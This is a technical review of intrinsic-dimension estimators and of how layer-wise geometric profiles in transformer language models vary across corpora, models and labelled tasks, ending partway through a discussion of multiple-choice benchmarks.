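# Do layer-wise geometric trends in language model representations generalise across tasks?

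## What is measured from layer to layer, and what it would mean for a trend to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word or part of a word. Each vector is a point in a space. If a researcher feeds a model several thousand texts and keeps one vector per text after layer 12, the vectors form a cloud of points. The shape of this cloud changes from layer to layer. A layer-wise profile plots one geometric measure of the cloud, computed at every layer, against depth.

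The layer-by-layer profile that has drawn the most attention is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of representations extends. In many models it rises through the early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle and falls again, a shape many papers call a "hunchback". It is less settled whether this trend, or any similar one, holds across tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, spotting an ungrammatical sentence or answering an exam question. If it did, researchers would know which layers to examine before collecting any data on a new task, but if it held only for some tasks, they would have to measure again for each new one.

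Much depends on which vectors a study collects, how it estimates their dimension, and what it counts as the same trend.

### From a prompt to a vector at every layer

The model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the open models that Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, examined, every vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

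h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The running sum h is called the residual stream. In Llama and Mistral, the attention output is added to the sum before the MLP runs, while in Pythia the two run in parallel. After the last layer, the model rescales the final sum, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

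A study can therefore measure h or m. The hidden state after layer 20 still contains everything that the previous nineteen layers added, so its cloud tends to resemble the one from layer 19. The MLP output at layer 20 contains only what that block adds. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) extracted both from 28 models and found distinct peaks and steep late declines in the MLP outputs, but more gradual profiles in the residual stream. Two papers can thus correctly report different humps for the same model on the same task if one measures h and the other measures m.

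Transformers are convenient for this kind of work because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, their vectors have the same number of components at every layer, whereas in convolutional networks for images the number varies. A change in the measured dimension of a transformer's cloud therefore cannot come from a change in the dimension of the surrounding space.

### Two kinds of point cloud

Most work on tasks builds each point cloud from many prompts. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, turned 5,000 examples from a dataset into prompts and kept only the final token's hidden state, which gives 5,000 points at each layer. The final token is the natural choice because attention in these models runs only backwards, so no other position can draw on the whole prompt, and because the model predicts its answer from this token's hidden state.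 Joshi and colleagues do the same with multiple-choice questions, for which the next token should be the letter of the correct option.

Prompts written to a fixed template often end in the same token. If the model does not add position information to its starting vectors, the final-token vectors for these prompts are identical before layer 1, and all later spread among them comes from what attention has brought in from earlier in the prompt.

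Viswanathan and colleagues instead build each cloud from all the tokens of a single text. They cut every text to its first 1,024 tokens so that length cannot bias the estimates, compute a profile for each text separately and average the profiles over 2,244 texts. A token cloud shows how a model spreads out the parts of one text, which need not involve a task, whereas a last-token cloud shows how it spreads out the examples of a task.

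The intrinsic dimension of token clouds and that of last-token clouds can change in opposite directions. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a text, the intrinsic dimension of its token cloud reached a higher peak. They contrast this with earlier work on last-token clouds, which found a lower dimension for shuffled prompts than for intact ones. A pattern found in token clouds is therefore weak evidence about last-token clouds, which most of the comparisons between tasks use.

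### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud locally. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral takes up three-dimensional space, but its ID is 2 because there are only two independent directions to move in along the sheet. Similarly, a cloud of 4,096-entry vectors may have an ID of a few tens or less. Linear methods such as principal component analysis miss this low dimension when the cloud is curved, because they fit a flat subspace to the whole cloud. Researchers therefore mostly use estimators based only on the distances between near neighbours.

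The most common estimator of intrinsic dimension is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"). Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It gives an estimate of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet.

For any point in the cloud, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Assume the points lie on a surface of dimension d and their density ρ is constant out to the distance r₂. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume ωr^d, where ω depends only on d. The ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has volume v₁ = ωr₁^d, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). If the points fall independently of one another (a Poisson process), v₁ and v₂ are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ.

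For two such quantities, the chance that v₂/v₁ exceeds a number t is 1/(1 + t). The density ρ has dropped out, which is what makes the method attractive: it does not matter whether the cloud is thick or thin at this spot. Now write μ = r₂/r₁. From the definitions, v₂/v₁ = μ^d − 1. The chance that μ exceeds some value x is therefore 1/(1 + x^d − 1), or

P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. Its density is dμ^(−d−1), so a sample of N points has the log-likelihood N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

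d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Suppose that five points have ratios of second-nearest to nearest neighbour distance of 1.05, 1.02, 1.10, 1.03 and 1.08. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.0488, 0.0198, 0.0953, 0.0296 and 0.0770, which add up to 0.2704. Dividing five by this sum gives an estimated dimension of about 18.5. The estimate is high because each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. This is typical of high-dimensional spaces, where nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface.

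Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The formula also slightly overestimates the dimension on average. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by using N − 1 in the numerator, which lowers the estimate from 18.5 to 14.8. With thousands of points the correction is negligible. By the paper's variance formula, the standard error of the corrected estimate is d/√(N − 2), or 58 per cent of d for five points and 1.4 per cent for 5,000. This assumes that the ratios are independent, which is not quite true because neighbouring points share neighbours.

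Facco and colleagues fitted a line instead of using this closed formula. They plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ, and took the slope of a straight line through the origin as the estimate. They also discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can change the slope a lot. On a heavy-tailed sample in 20 dimensions, the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed fit gave 22.16, while on a uniform cube in 14 dimensions, trimming only moved the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91. Papers that report "TwoNN" may have used either method, though Janapati and Ji describe the fit.

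### Maximum likelihood with more neighbours, and GRIDE

TwoNN throws away every neighbour after the second. An older method by Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, keeps the first k. Let T_j(x) be the distance from a point x to its j-th neighbour. The estimate at x is

d_k(x) = ( 1/(k−1) · Σ ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) )^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

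Joshi and colleagues print the formula without the final exponent, and as printed it gives the reciprocal of the dimension. For a point with k = 2 and a ratio of 1.05, it gives 0.049 instead of the correct 20.5. This is most likely a slip in the write-up, since a profile of dimensions below one would have been hard to overlook.

Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points, and then over values of k from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani objected that maximising the likelihood requires averaging the inverses and inverting the result. The choice can make a large difference. With k = 2, the five ratios above give separate estimates of 20.5, 50.5, 10.5, 33.8 and 13.0. Their plain average is 25.7, pulled up by the one point whose neighbours are almost equidistant. MacKay and Ghahramani's method gives 18.5, the TwoNN value. The gap narrows as k grows, because each point's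 estimate becomes less noisy.

The third estimator in common use is GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues. It also takes one ratio per point, but between neighbours further out: μ = r(n₂)/r(n₁), usually with n₂ twice n₁. Under the same assumptions as before, the density of this ratio is

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / ( μ^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂−n₁, n₁) ),

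where B is the beta function, here just a constant that makes the total probability one. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the bracket and the constant both become 1, and what remains is the Pareto density of TwoNN. For larger neighbourhoods no closed formula for d exists, but the log-likelihood has a single peak that a computer finds easily. (The term (n₂ − n₁ − 1) also multiplies a sum in that log-likelihood; Joshi and colleagues print it there with a plus one, although they give the density correctly.) Running GRIDE with n₁ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on shows how the estimate changes as one looks at the cloud more coarsely, without discarding any points.

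### How sample size and scale distort the estimate

That last feature is useful because the dimension of a real cloud depends on the scale at which it is measured. A plane with a little noise in twenty other directions is two-dimensional at large scales and much higher-dimensional at small ones. Facco and colleagues simulated this case with 50,000 points. Random subsamples of about 1,000 gave the correct ID of 2, but larger subsamples gave higher values because the nearest neighbours were so close that the estimator was measuring the noise.

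Denti and colleagues give a starker example, a noisy spiral with a true dimension of 1, made up of 5,000 points in three-dimensional space. TwoNN estimates its dimension as 2.99. GRIDE estimates 2.70 when it compares the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 with the 750th and 1,500th. Thinning the data, as Facco and colleagues suggest, works less well here. With one point in a thousand left, TwoNN estimates 1.71, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37.

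Wide neighbourhoods can also bias the estimates. Using samples of 10,000 points drawn uniformly from cubes of two to ten dimensions, Denti and colleagues found that the estimates fell further below the true dimension as the neighbourhoods grew, and approached 1 when the neighbourhoods included most of the sample. However, in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) warn that a curved surface can appear to have too many dimensions at large scales. They propose choosing the neighbourhood separately for each point, as the largest one within which the density still looks constant.

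High intrinsic dimensions are hard to estimate at any scale. The average of μ is d/(d − 1), as Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) note in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. This average is 2 for d = 2, but 1.026 for d = 40 and 1.020 for d = 50, so even small violations of the constant-density assumption can make 40 and 50 dimensions hard to tell apart. The number of points needed to fill a space evenly also grows exponentially with its dimension, so no dataset has enough points when the dimension is high. Denti and colleagues therefore treat estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds. Levina and Bickel had already found a downward bias that grows with dimension and shrinks with sample size, and Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, consider all earlier estimators unreliable where the data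 are locally too sparse.

Later benchmarks are consistent with this. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that TwoNN improves markedly as the sample grows from 500 to 2,000 points and becomes nearly unbiased on the shapes that suit it, but still performs poorly in high dimensions. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) finds the same tendency to underestimate, and that Gaussian noise is a problem for most methods.

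A dataset of 500 prompts and one of 5,000 can give different ID estimates even if the model treats the two tasks identically, so a careful study draws the same number of prompts from each. The estimates can still differ if the examples in one dataset resemble one another more, because those examples lie closer together and TwoNN then measures that dataset at a finer scale. Comparing layers within one dataset is more reliable because every layer has the same number of points. If the bias only grows with dimension, the layer with the highest ID will still have the highest estimate, but the hump in the profile will look flatter than it is because underestimation is greatest at the peak.

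### Five senses in which a trend could generalise

A trend can generalise to another task in the sense that the profile has the same shape, its peak is at the same depth, the measure reaches the same level, the measure has the same relation to accuracy, or the cloud extends in the same directions in representation space. Studies seldom test more than two or three of these, and finding that a trend generalises in one sense is little evidence that it does in the others. Three invented profiles, each with an ID at five evenly spaced depths, show why.

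| Profile | ID at the five depths | Relative depth of peak | Normalised area | Correlation with "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 1.00 |
| Flat | 12, 14, 16, 14, 12 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Late | 10, 10, 20, 30, 20 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 0.29 |

Correlation, the usual test of shape, measures whether two profiles rise and fall in the same pattern, regardless of their averages or the size of their swings. At each depth, the flat profile's deviation from its average is exactly a fifth of the tall profile's, so the two correlate perfectly. Yet the dimension triples on the way to the peak in the tall profile and grows by only a third in the flat one. If a paper reported only correlations, the trend would appear to generalise completely across these two tasks, even though the model expands its representations much more in one than in the other.

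The late and tall profiles are both humps that reach the same height, but their correlation is only 0.29 because the late one peaks one step later. In this toy case, a step is a fifth of the model's depth. In a 32-layer model, a shift of one layer would lower the correlation much less, but a shift of several layers can still remove most of it if the hump is narrow. A low correlation may therefore mean that the trend is absent on the second task, or that it is present at a different depth. Reporting the relative depth of the peak alongside the correlation distinguishes the two cases.

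The level of a measure needs a summary figure. Janapati and Ji use what they call the normalised area under the curve: they average each pair of neighbouring layers, add up the averages and divide by the number of layers L,

area = (1/L) · Σ (ID_i + ID_(i+1))/2, with i running from 1 to L − 1.

By this figure, the tall and late profiles are close together, at 16.0 and 15.0, and the flat one is the outlier, at 11.2. Correlation groups these profiles the opposite way. Two studies of the same data could therefore disagree about which tasks are alike because one compared the curves by shape and the other by area. Estimator bias also distorts level the most.

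A link between geometry and accuracy is a claim about several profiles. Suppose that three models have areas of 10, 12 and 14 on a sentiment task and score 50, 60 and 70 per cent on it. On a grammar task the same models have the same areas but score 70, 60 and 50 per cent. Shape, peak and level could all carry over perfectly between the two tasks, even though a larger area goes with higher accuracy on the first and lower accuracy on the second. The comparison can also be made across different numbers of shots (solved examples placed in the prompt) or successive stages of fine-tuning, and the link may hold in one of these settings and fail in another.

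Intrinsic dimension (ID) contains no information about direction because it depends only on distances, which stay the same when a cloud of points is rotated. One task's cloud might vary only along the first twenty of 4,096 coordinates and another's only along the next twenty. Both would have an ID of 20, possibly at every layer, but they would share no directions. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden states, would learn nothing from the first cloud that helped it with the second. Two clouds can also share directions but differ in ID. A cloud that uses ten of another's twenty directions overlaps with it heavily but has half its ID.

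Which sense of "generalise" matters depends on the use. To choose a layer to study on a new task, researchers only need the peak to stay at the same layer. To judge a model by its geometry without labelled answers, they need the link between geometry and accuracy to hold. Applying a probe trained on one task to another requires the tasks to share directions, which matching humps don't guarantee. The same distinctions apply to other quantities that researchers track across layers, such as curvature or effective rank (a count of the directions that carry most of a cloud's variance).

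### The tasks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of English datasets. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, labelled as acceptable English or not. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions that require everyday knowledge, such as where one would usually find a certain object. In COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, the task is to pick the more plausible of two causes or effects for a short statement. AG News contains news items labelled by topic as world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains four-option exam questions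 in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law.

Some studies, including Janapati and Ji's, also use two inference datasets. MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and QNLI tests whether it can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The number of options differs from task to task, so 50 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing on COPA, but it is twice the guessing rate on MMLU and two and a half times the guessing rate on CommonsenseQA.

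## Profiles measured on ordinary text

The simplest way to look for a common profile is to run ordinary text through a model, without a question or instruction, and measure the cloud of representations at every layer. Layer-by-layer measurement began with work on image classifiers, in which the intrinsic dimension (ID) rises and then falls. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, first applied it to transformers for proteins and images.

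### Expansion and contraction in protein and image transformers

Valeriani and colleagues studied ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT), which learns to predict the next pixel of a picture. They ran 25,299 proteins through three sizes of ESM-2 (35 million to 3 billion parameters) and 90,000 photographs through three sizes of iGPT (76 million to 1.4 billion). To get one point per input, they averaged the vectors of all its tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. They then estimated the ID with TwoNN.

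In the protein models, the ID rose over roughly the first third of the layers, to about 20, 25 and 32 in order of model size. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again near the output. In the iGPT models, the ID peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. In the two larger ones it dropped to about 22 at 40 per cent of the depth and then rose to a shallower late peak, while in the smallest it had a single peak.

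Valeriani and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap to see whether the points also moved relative to one another. For each input, they measured the share of nearest neighbours at one layer that were still nearest neighbours at the next. Neighbourhoods changed fastest where the dimension was high. In the protein models, consecutive layers shared about half of their neighbours during the first 40 per cent of the network. On the low-dimensional plateau that followed, consecutive layers in the larger models shared more than 90 per cent. The corresponding figures for iGPT were about 70 and 90 per cent.

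Valeriani and colleagues also measured label overlap, the fraction of an input's neighbours that share its label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins, and the overlap reached about 0.8 on the plateau but only 0.4 at the last hidden layer. For photographs, the label was the pictured category, and the overlap peaked near 40 per cent of the depth, reaching 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 for the three model sizes. They concluded that these models expand the data, compress it into a form in which neighbours are alike in meaning, and then decode it back into amino acids or pixels.

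"The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models" describes the profile as similar across "tasks", which here are training objectives such as filling in amino acids or predicting pixels. Its only results on language were preliminary. On film-review sentences, GPT-2 XL's profile lacked a late peak like iGPT's, and Llama 2 70B's had three peaks and two minima. In Llama 2, the overlap with sentiment labels was highest at the earlier minimum, at a relative depth of 0.3.

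### Five language models on three corpora

The most thorough study of language models on ordinary text is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). It covers Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OPT-6.7B and OLMo-7B, which all have the same depth and vector length. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries, from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), the Pile (a mixture of web pages, code, books and papers) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). They divided each corpus's sequences into five sets of 10,000. They kept the last token's hidden state and estimated the intrinsic dimension (ID) with GRIDE, in most cases by comparing distances to roughly the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

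All five models had a hump in ID. In four of them it began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or from about 0.2 to 0.6 in relative depth. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.53 to 0.72. A researcher who picked layer 10 because it lies inside Llama's hump would miss OPT's. The ID was in the tens throughout, a tiny fraction of the vectors' 4,096 entries, and Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks. Among Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the peak grew with size, mostly between the two smaller models.

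The hump began at nearly the same layer on all three corpora, but Bookcorpus gave a lower ID than the other two in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because Bookcorpus, an all-lower-case collection of novels, is the least like the models' training text. When they lengthened the Pile sequences to 128 tokens for Pythia and OPT, the results hardly changed.

Every model also had a late peak near the output, which was lower than the main one except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with TwoNN on 100-word passages and six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new. They again found a mid-network peak in all six models, but a late peak only in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B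 had shown a late peak in the earlier study but did not in this one, so the late peak may depend on passage length or the estimator.

*Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), which tests geometric measures as a way of evaluating text without human annotation, finds the same main hump in every model it uses for the measurements.

### Shuffled text and earlier stages of training

The hump requires both a trained model and coherent text, so neither the architecture nor the mix of words in the corpus is enough to produce it. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The ID of the shuffled text stayed low at every layer. They also measured Pythia at several points in its training. The peak was absent before training, and as training went on, the ID rose and the profile became more sharply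 peaked.

Differences in neighbourhood size slightly weaken the comparison with shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues chose the size separately for each combination of model and corpus, at the point where the estimate levelled off, and in 12 of the 15 combinations the size for shuffled text differed from that for intact text. Halving or doubling the size barely changed their profiles, but some of the sizes for shuffled and intact text differed fourfold. These differences are unlikely to explain why the peak disappeared, though a comparison at matched sizes would settle the question.

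### How neighbours change at the peak

Cheng and colleagues tracked neighbours with a measure called information imbalance. Take two clouds A and B of the same N inputs. For each input i, find its nearest neighbour j in A, and look up the rank of j among the neighbours of i in B, written r^B_ij. Then

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) · Σ r^B_ij, summed over the N pairs.

If the nearest neighbours are the same in both clouds, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to zero. If A gives no information about B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is close to 1. With 10,000 inputs, a value of 0.1 means that an input's nearest neighbour in A is on average its 500th nearest in B. The measure is asymmetric, so A may predict B better than B predicts A.

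The imbalance from each layer back to the first layer peaked at about the same depth as the ID, though less clearly in OLMo. Sequences that are close together in the middle of the network thus tend to be far apart at the start. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This number dipped at the ID peak, so the neighbourhoods there also differ from those in later layers.

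They then compared different models on the same sequences. Low imbalances were concentrated where both models' layers had high ID, which means that sequences had similar neighbours in both models. The high-ID layers of Pythia and OPT predicted those of other models better than the reverse, while the imbalance between Pythia and OPT was small in both directions. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched well, so two models can agree without a high ID.

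Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to the information imbalance, including the neighbourhood overlap that Valeriani and colleagues had used. Only linear centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two clouds, gave interpretable results, and these broadly agreed with those from the information imbalance.

### Why Cheng and colleagues call the peak a phase of abstraction

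The geometry shows that the representations change at the peak, but not what they then encode. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by training probes on the hidden states of each layer, using five tests. In two, the probe predicts surface features of a sentence: how many tokens it has, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. In the other three, the probe detects whether two neighbouring tokens have been swapped, whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, and whether the order of two joined clauses has been reversed.

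Accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at or just before the start of the peak, even in OPT, where the peak comes late. Accuracy on word content also fell as the ID rose, and tended to recover after the peak. On the three tests of grammar and meaning, accuracy was generally at or near its highest within the peak. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off there. Cheng and colleagues infer that a model completes its first full analysis of grammar and meaning in these layers, losing surface detail in the process, and later uses that analysis to predict the next token.

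They also relate the peak to model quality, measured by surprisal. Surprisal is higher when a model gave the actual next token a lower probability, so a lower average is better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier onset of the peak went with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01), and a higher peak did so more weakly (−0.46, p = 0.09). However, the 15 points come from only five models, and the three for OPT all have a late onset, so OPT alone may account for much of the result.

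Interpreting the peak as a sign of abstraction conflicts with Valeriani and colleagues' view that the most meaningful representations lie in the valley after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and used nearest neighbours instead of trained probes. The use of neighbours may matter a great deal, because a trained probe can detect a property that accounts for little of the variation among representations, whereas inputs with the same label become neighbours only if that label dominates the distances between them. Probes could therefore detect information about meaning at the peak, before it dominates those distances in the valley. The probe results fit this account, because accuracy mostly stayed level after the peak. They suggest where abstract information first becomes easy to read out, but not that it is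 found only there.

Brain recordings indirectly support some form of abstraction in the middle layers. Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, start from the fact that middle layers predict brain responses to language better than output layers do, and argue that models process text in two phases, which emerge during training. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that two models' hidden states for image captions best predicted activity in high-level visual cortex immediately after the last phase of high ID. That is slightly later than Cheng and colleagues' account would suggest, and closer to the valley.

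### Six smaller models and 1,800 tokens

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) extends the evidence to six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All six profiles rise and then fall, peaking at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the depth. Mabrok calls this shape an "hourglass", although the profiles are highest in the middle, where an hourglass is narrowest. The paper also claims that the height of the peak hardly depends on the length of the vectors.

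| Model | Vector length | Peak ID, TwoNN | Peak ID, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

These figures come from very little text. Mabrok took the hidden state at every token position in randomly selected WikiText-103 passages, which gave about 1,800 vectors per layer. Two of the 2,244 texts that Viswanathan and colleagues averaged over contain more tokens than that. The standard error of a TwoNN estimate near 20 would be about 0.5 if the 1,800 points were independent, but tokens from the same passage are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. With so few passages, the results may also partly reflect their subject matter.

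The models also agree less closely than they appear to in the TwoNN column. From the smaller to the larger model of each family, the TwoNN peak rises by 2 to 7 per cent, but the maximum-likelihood peak rises by 10 to 17 per cent. TwoNN's downward bias on small samples could have reduced real differences between models. The table is therefore poor evidence for a constant peak of about 20, though it is good evidence that the ID is far below the length of the vectors. Since these are token clouds, their ID levels can't be compared directly with those of Cheng and colleagues' last-token clouds.

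### How the final words of a sample affect its ID

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000, while keeping the number of passages at 10,000. The ID of the last-token cloud depended strongly on the number of different nouns, and whether it rose or fell with that number depended on the size of the neighbourhood.

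Passages ending in the same word tend to lie close together. If a word ends more passages than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, those neighbours all end in that word, and the ID reflects how much the word's vector varies with context. If it ends only a few passages, the neighbours end in other words, and the ID reflects the variety of the vocabulary. Fewer distinct nouns gave a higher ID when both neighbours in the distance ratio shared the final word, and a lower ID when neither did.

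This rule affects Cheng and colleagues' estimates, which use distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. If a final word occurs more than 64 times in 10,000 sequences, as "the" surely does, both neighbours can end in that same word, but if it occurs 32 times or fewer, even the 32nd neighbour must end in a different one. Their ID therefore mixes two different quantities, in proportions that depend on the corpus. The lower ID on Bookcorpus could come from the words that end its sequences rather than from the model's unfamiliarity with novels. The comparison with shuffled text is safer, because shuffling preserves word frequencies and so leaves the mix of final words much the same.

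The mix can even reverse a comparison. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher ID than prepositions at nearly every layer, but when Osman and colleagues matched the samples at 25 different words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher ID. The mix can sometimes change the shape of a profile too. In samples at the boundary between the two cases, the ID rose to a pronounced peak in the last layers. Other samples lacked this peak, which is another reason to be cautious about the late peak.

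Osman and colleagues also found that in the early and middle layers, a passage's neighbours were almost all passages ending in the same word, and that passages with different final words began to mix only later. This qualifies the abstraction reading, because representations around the peak are still grouped by final word, even if the model loses other surface detail there.

### Varying the corpus is not varying the task

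Across these measurements, a hump in the middle layers is the normal result for a trained language model on coherent English text. It appears in novels, encyclopedia articles and mixed web text, and in models from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The hump's position is stable across corpora for a given model but differs between models, while its height varies across corpora. A profile on ordinary text is therefore a useful baseline. If the same model produced no hump on a grammar test, the cause would have to lie in the test, the prompt or the sampling, because the model can produce one.

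A model continues the text whether it is given a novel or an encyclopedia article. The next token can be almost anything, and the sequences end on thousands of different words. Task prompts allow only a few answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and templated prompts usually share their final token. The representations of such prompts therefore correspond to Osman and colleagues' samples in which every sequence ends with the same noun. Cheng and colleagues did not measure intrinsic dimension on task data, even for their sentiment and toxicity classifiers. They compared the accuracy of those classifiers with the peak in intrinsic dimension that they had found on the three general corpora.

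## Intrinsic dimension compared across labelled tasks

Ordinary text usually gives a hump in intrinsic dimension (ID), but the pattern may not hold when a model has to answer a question about each input. Joshi and colleagues tested many models on ten labelled datasets and report a hump on every one. Janapati and Ji tested four models on eight datasets and found the shape "highly dependent on the dataset". The two studies measured different vectors, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Their results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because AG News is the only dataset for which both papers state the shape of the profile, and both found a hump there.

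### An early hump on four question-answering datasets

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) measured ID before either comparison, in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, to detect false answers. They had Llama 2 7B answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets in its own words. It answered the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions from memory, while CoQA and TydiQA-GP supplied a passage containing the answer. At each layer, they took the last token's vector for every question, estimated the ID around it by maximum likelihood, and combined the estimates into one figure.

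All four profiles rose from the early layers to the middle and then fell. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information from the context in the early layers and condenses it in the later ones to choose a word. This pattern appeared both on TriviaQA, where the model answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, and on HotpotQA, where it answered only 26 per cent correctly.

This precedent is useful but narrow, because the published profiles come from a single model and all four datasets involve answering factual or reading questions. Each estimate also used the 500 nearest neighbours, a quarter of the points in the cloud, so the profiles describe the cloud only coarsely. When Yin and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the sample size, the estimates ranged from about 6 to 30, so the heights of the humps in these profiles can't be compared with those in other studies.

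### Ten datasets in one multiple-choice format

Joshi and colleagues covered far more kinds of task. They used AG News for topics, CoLA for grammar, and two sets of film-review sentences, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, for sentiment. For causal reasoning they used COPA and COLD, which has questions about causes and effects in everyday activities such as grocery shopping. They divided MMLU into four datasets: STEM, humanities, social sciences and other subjects.

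Every prompt opens with an instruction to choose the correct option, followed by a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:". Only the wording of the question changes with the task. For CoLA, for instance, the model has to pick "Unacceptable" or "Acceptable" for a sentence such as "The cat was bitten the mouse."

The paper covers 28 models, but its results tables for these datasets list only 19. The other nine are probably the Pythia models, which Joshi and colleagues used for separate experiments on arithmetic and on comparing years.

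Joshi and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the final token's MLP outputs and residual stream, mainly with GRIDE, using the distances to the 20th and 40th nearest neighbours. They also measured each layer's accuracy with the logit lens, which treats that layer as if it were the network's last. They multiplied the layer's residual-stream vector by the model's final vocabulary matrix and checked whether the correct letter scored highest.

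The intrinsic dimension (ID) of the MLP outputs followed a hump-shaped profile across layers on all the datasets. In the Llama models, the ID peaked sharply on COPA, and accuracy jumped as the ID fell after the peak. On MMLU STEM, the profile was flatter, with no prominent fall, and accuracy climbed steadily from layer to layer. In larger models, the ID tended to peak earlier in the network and end lower.

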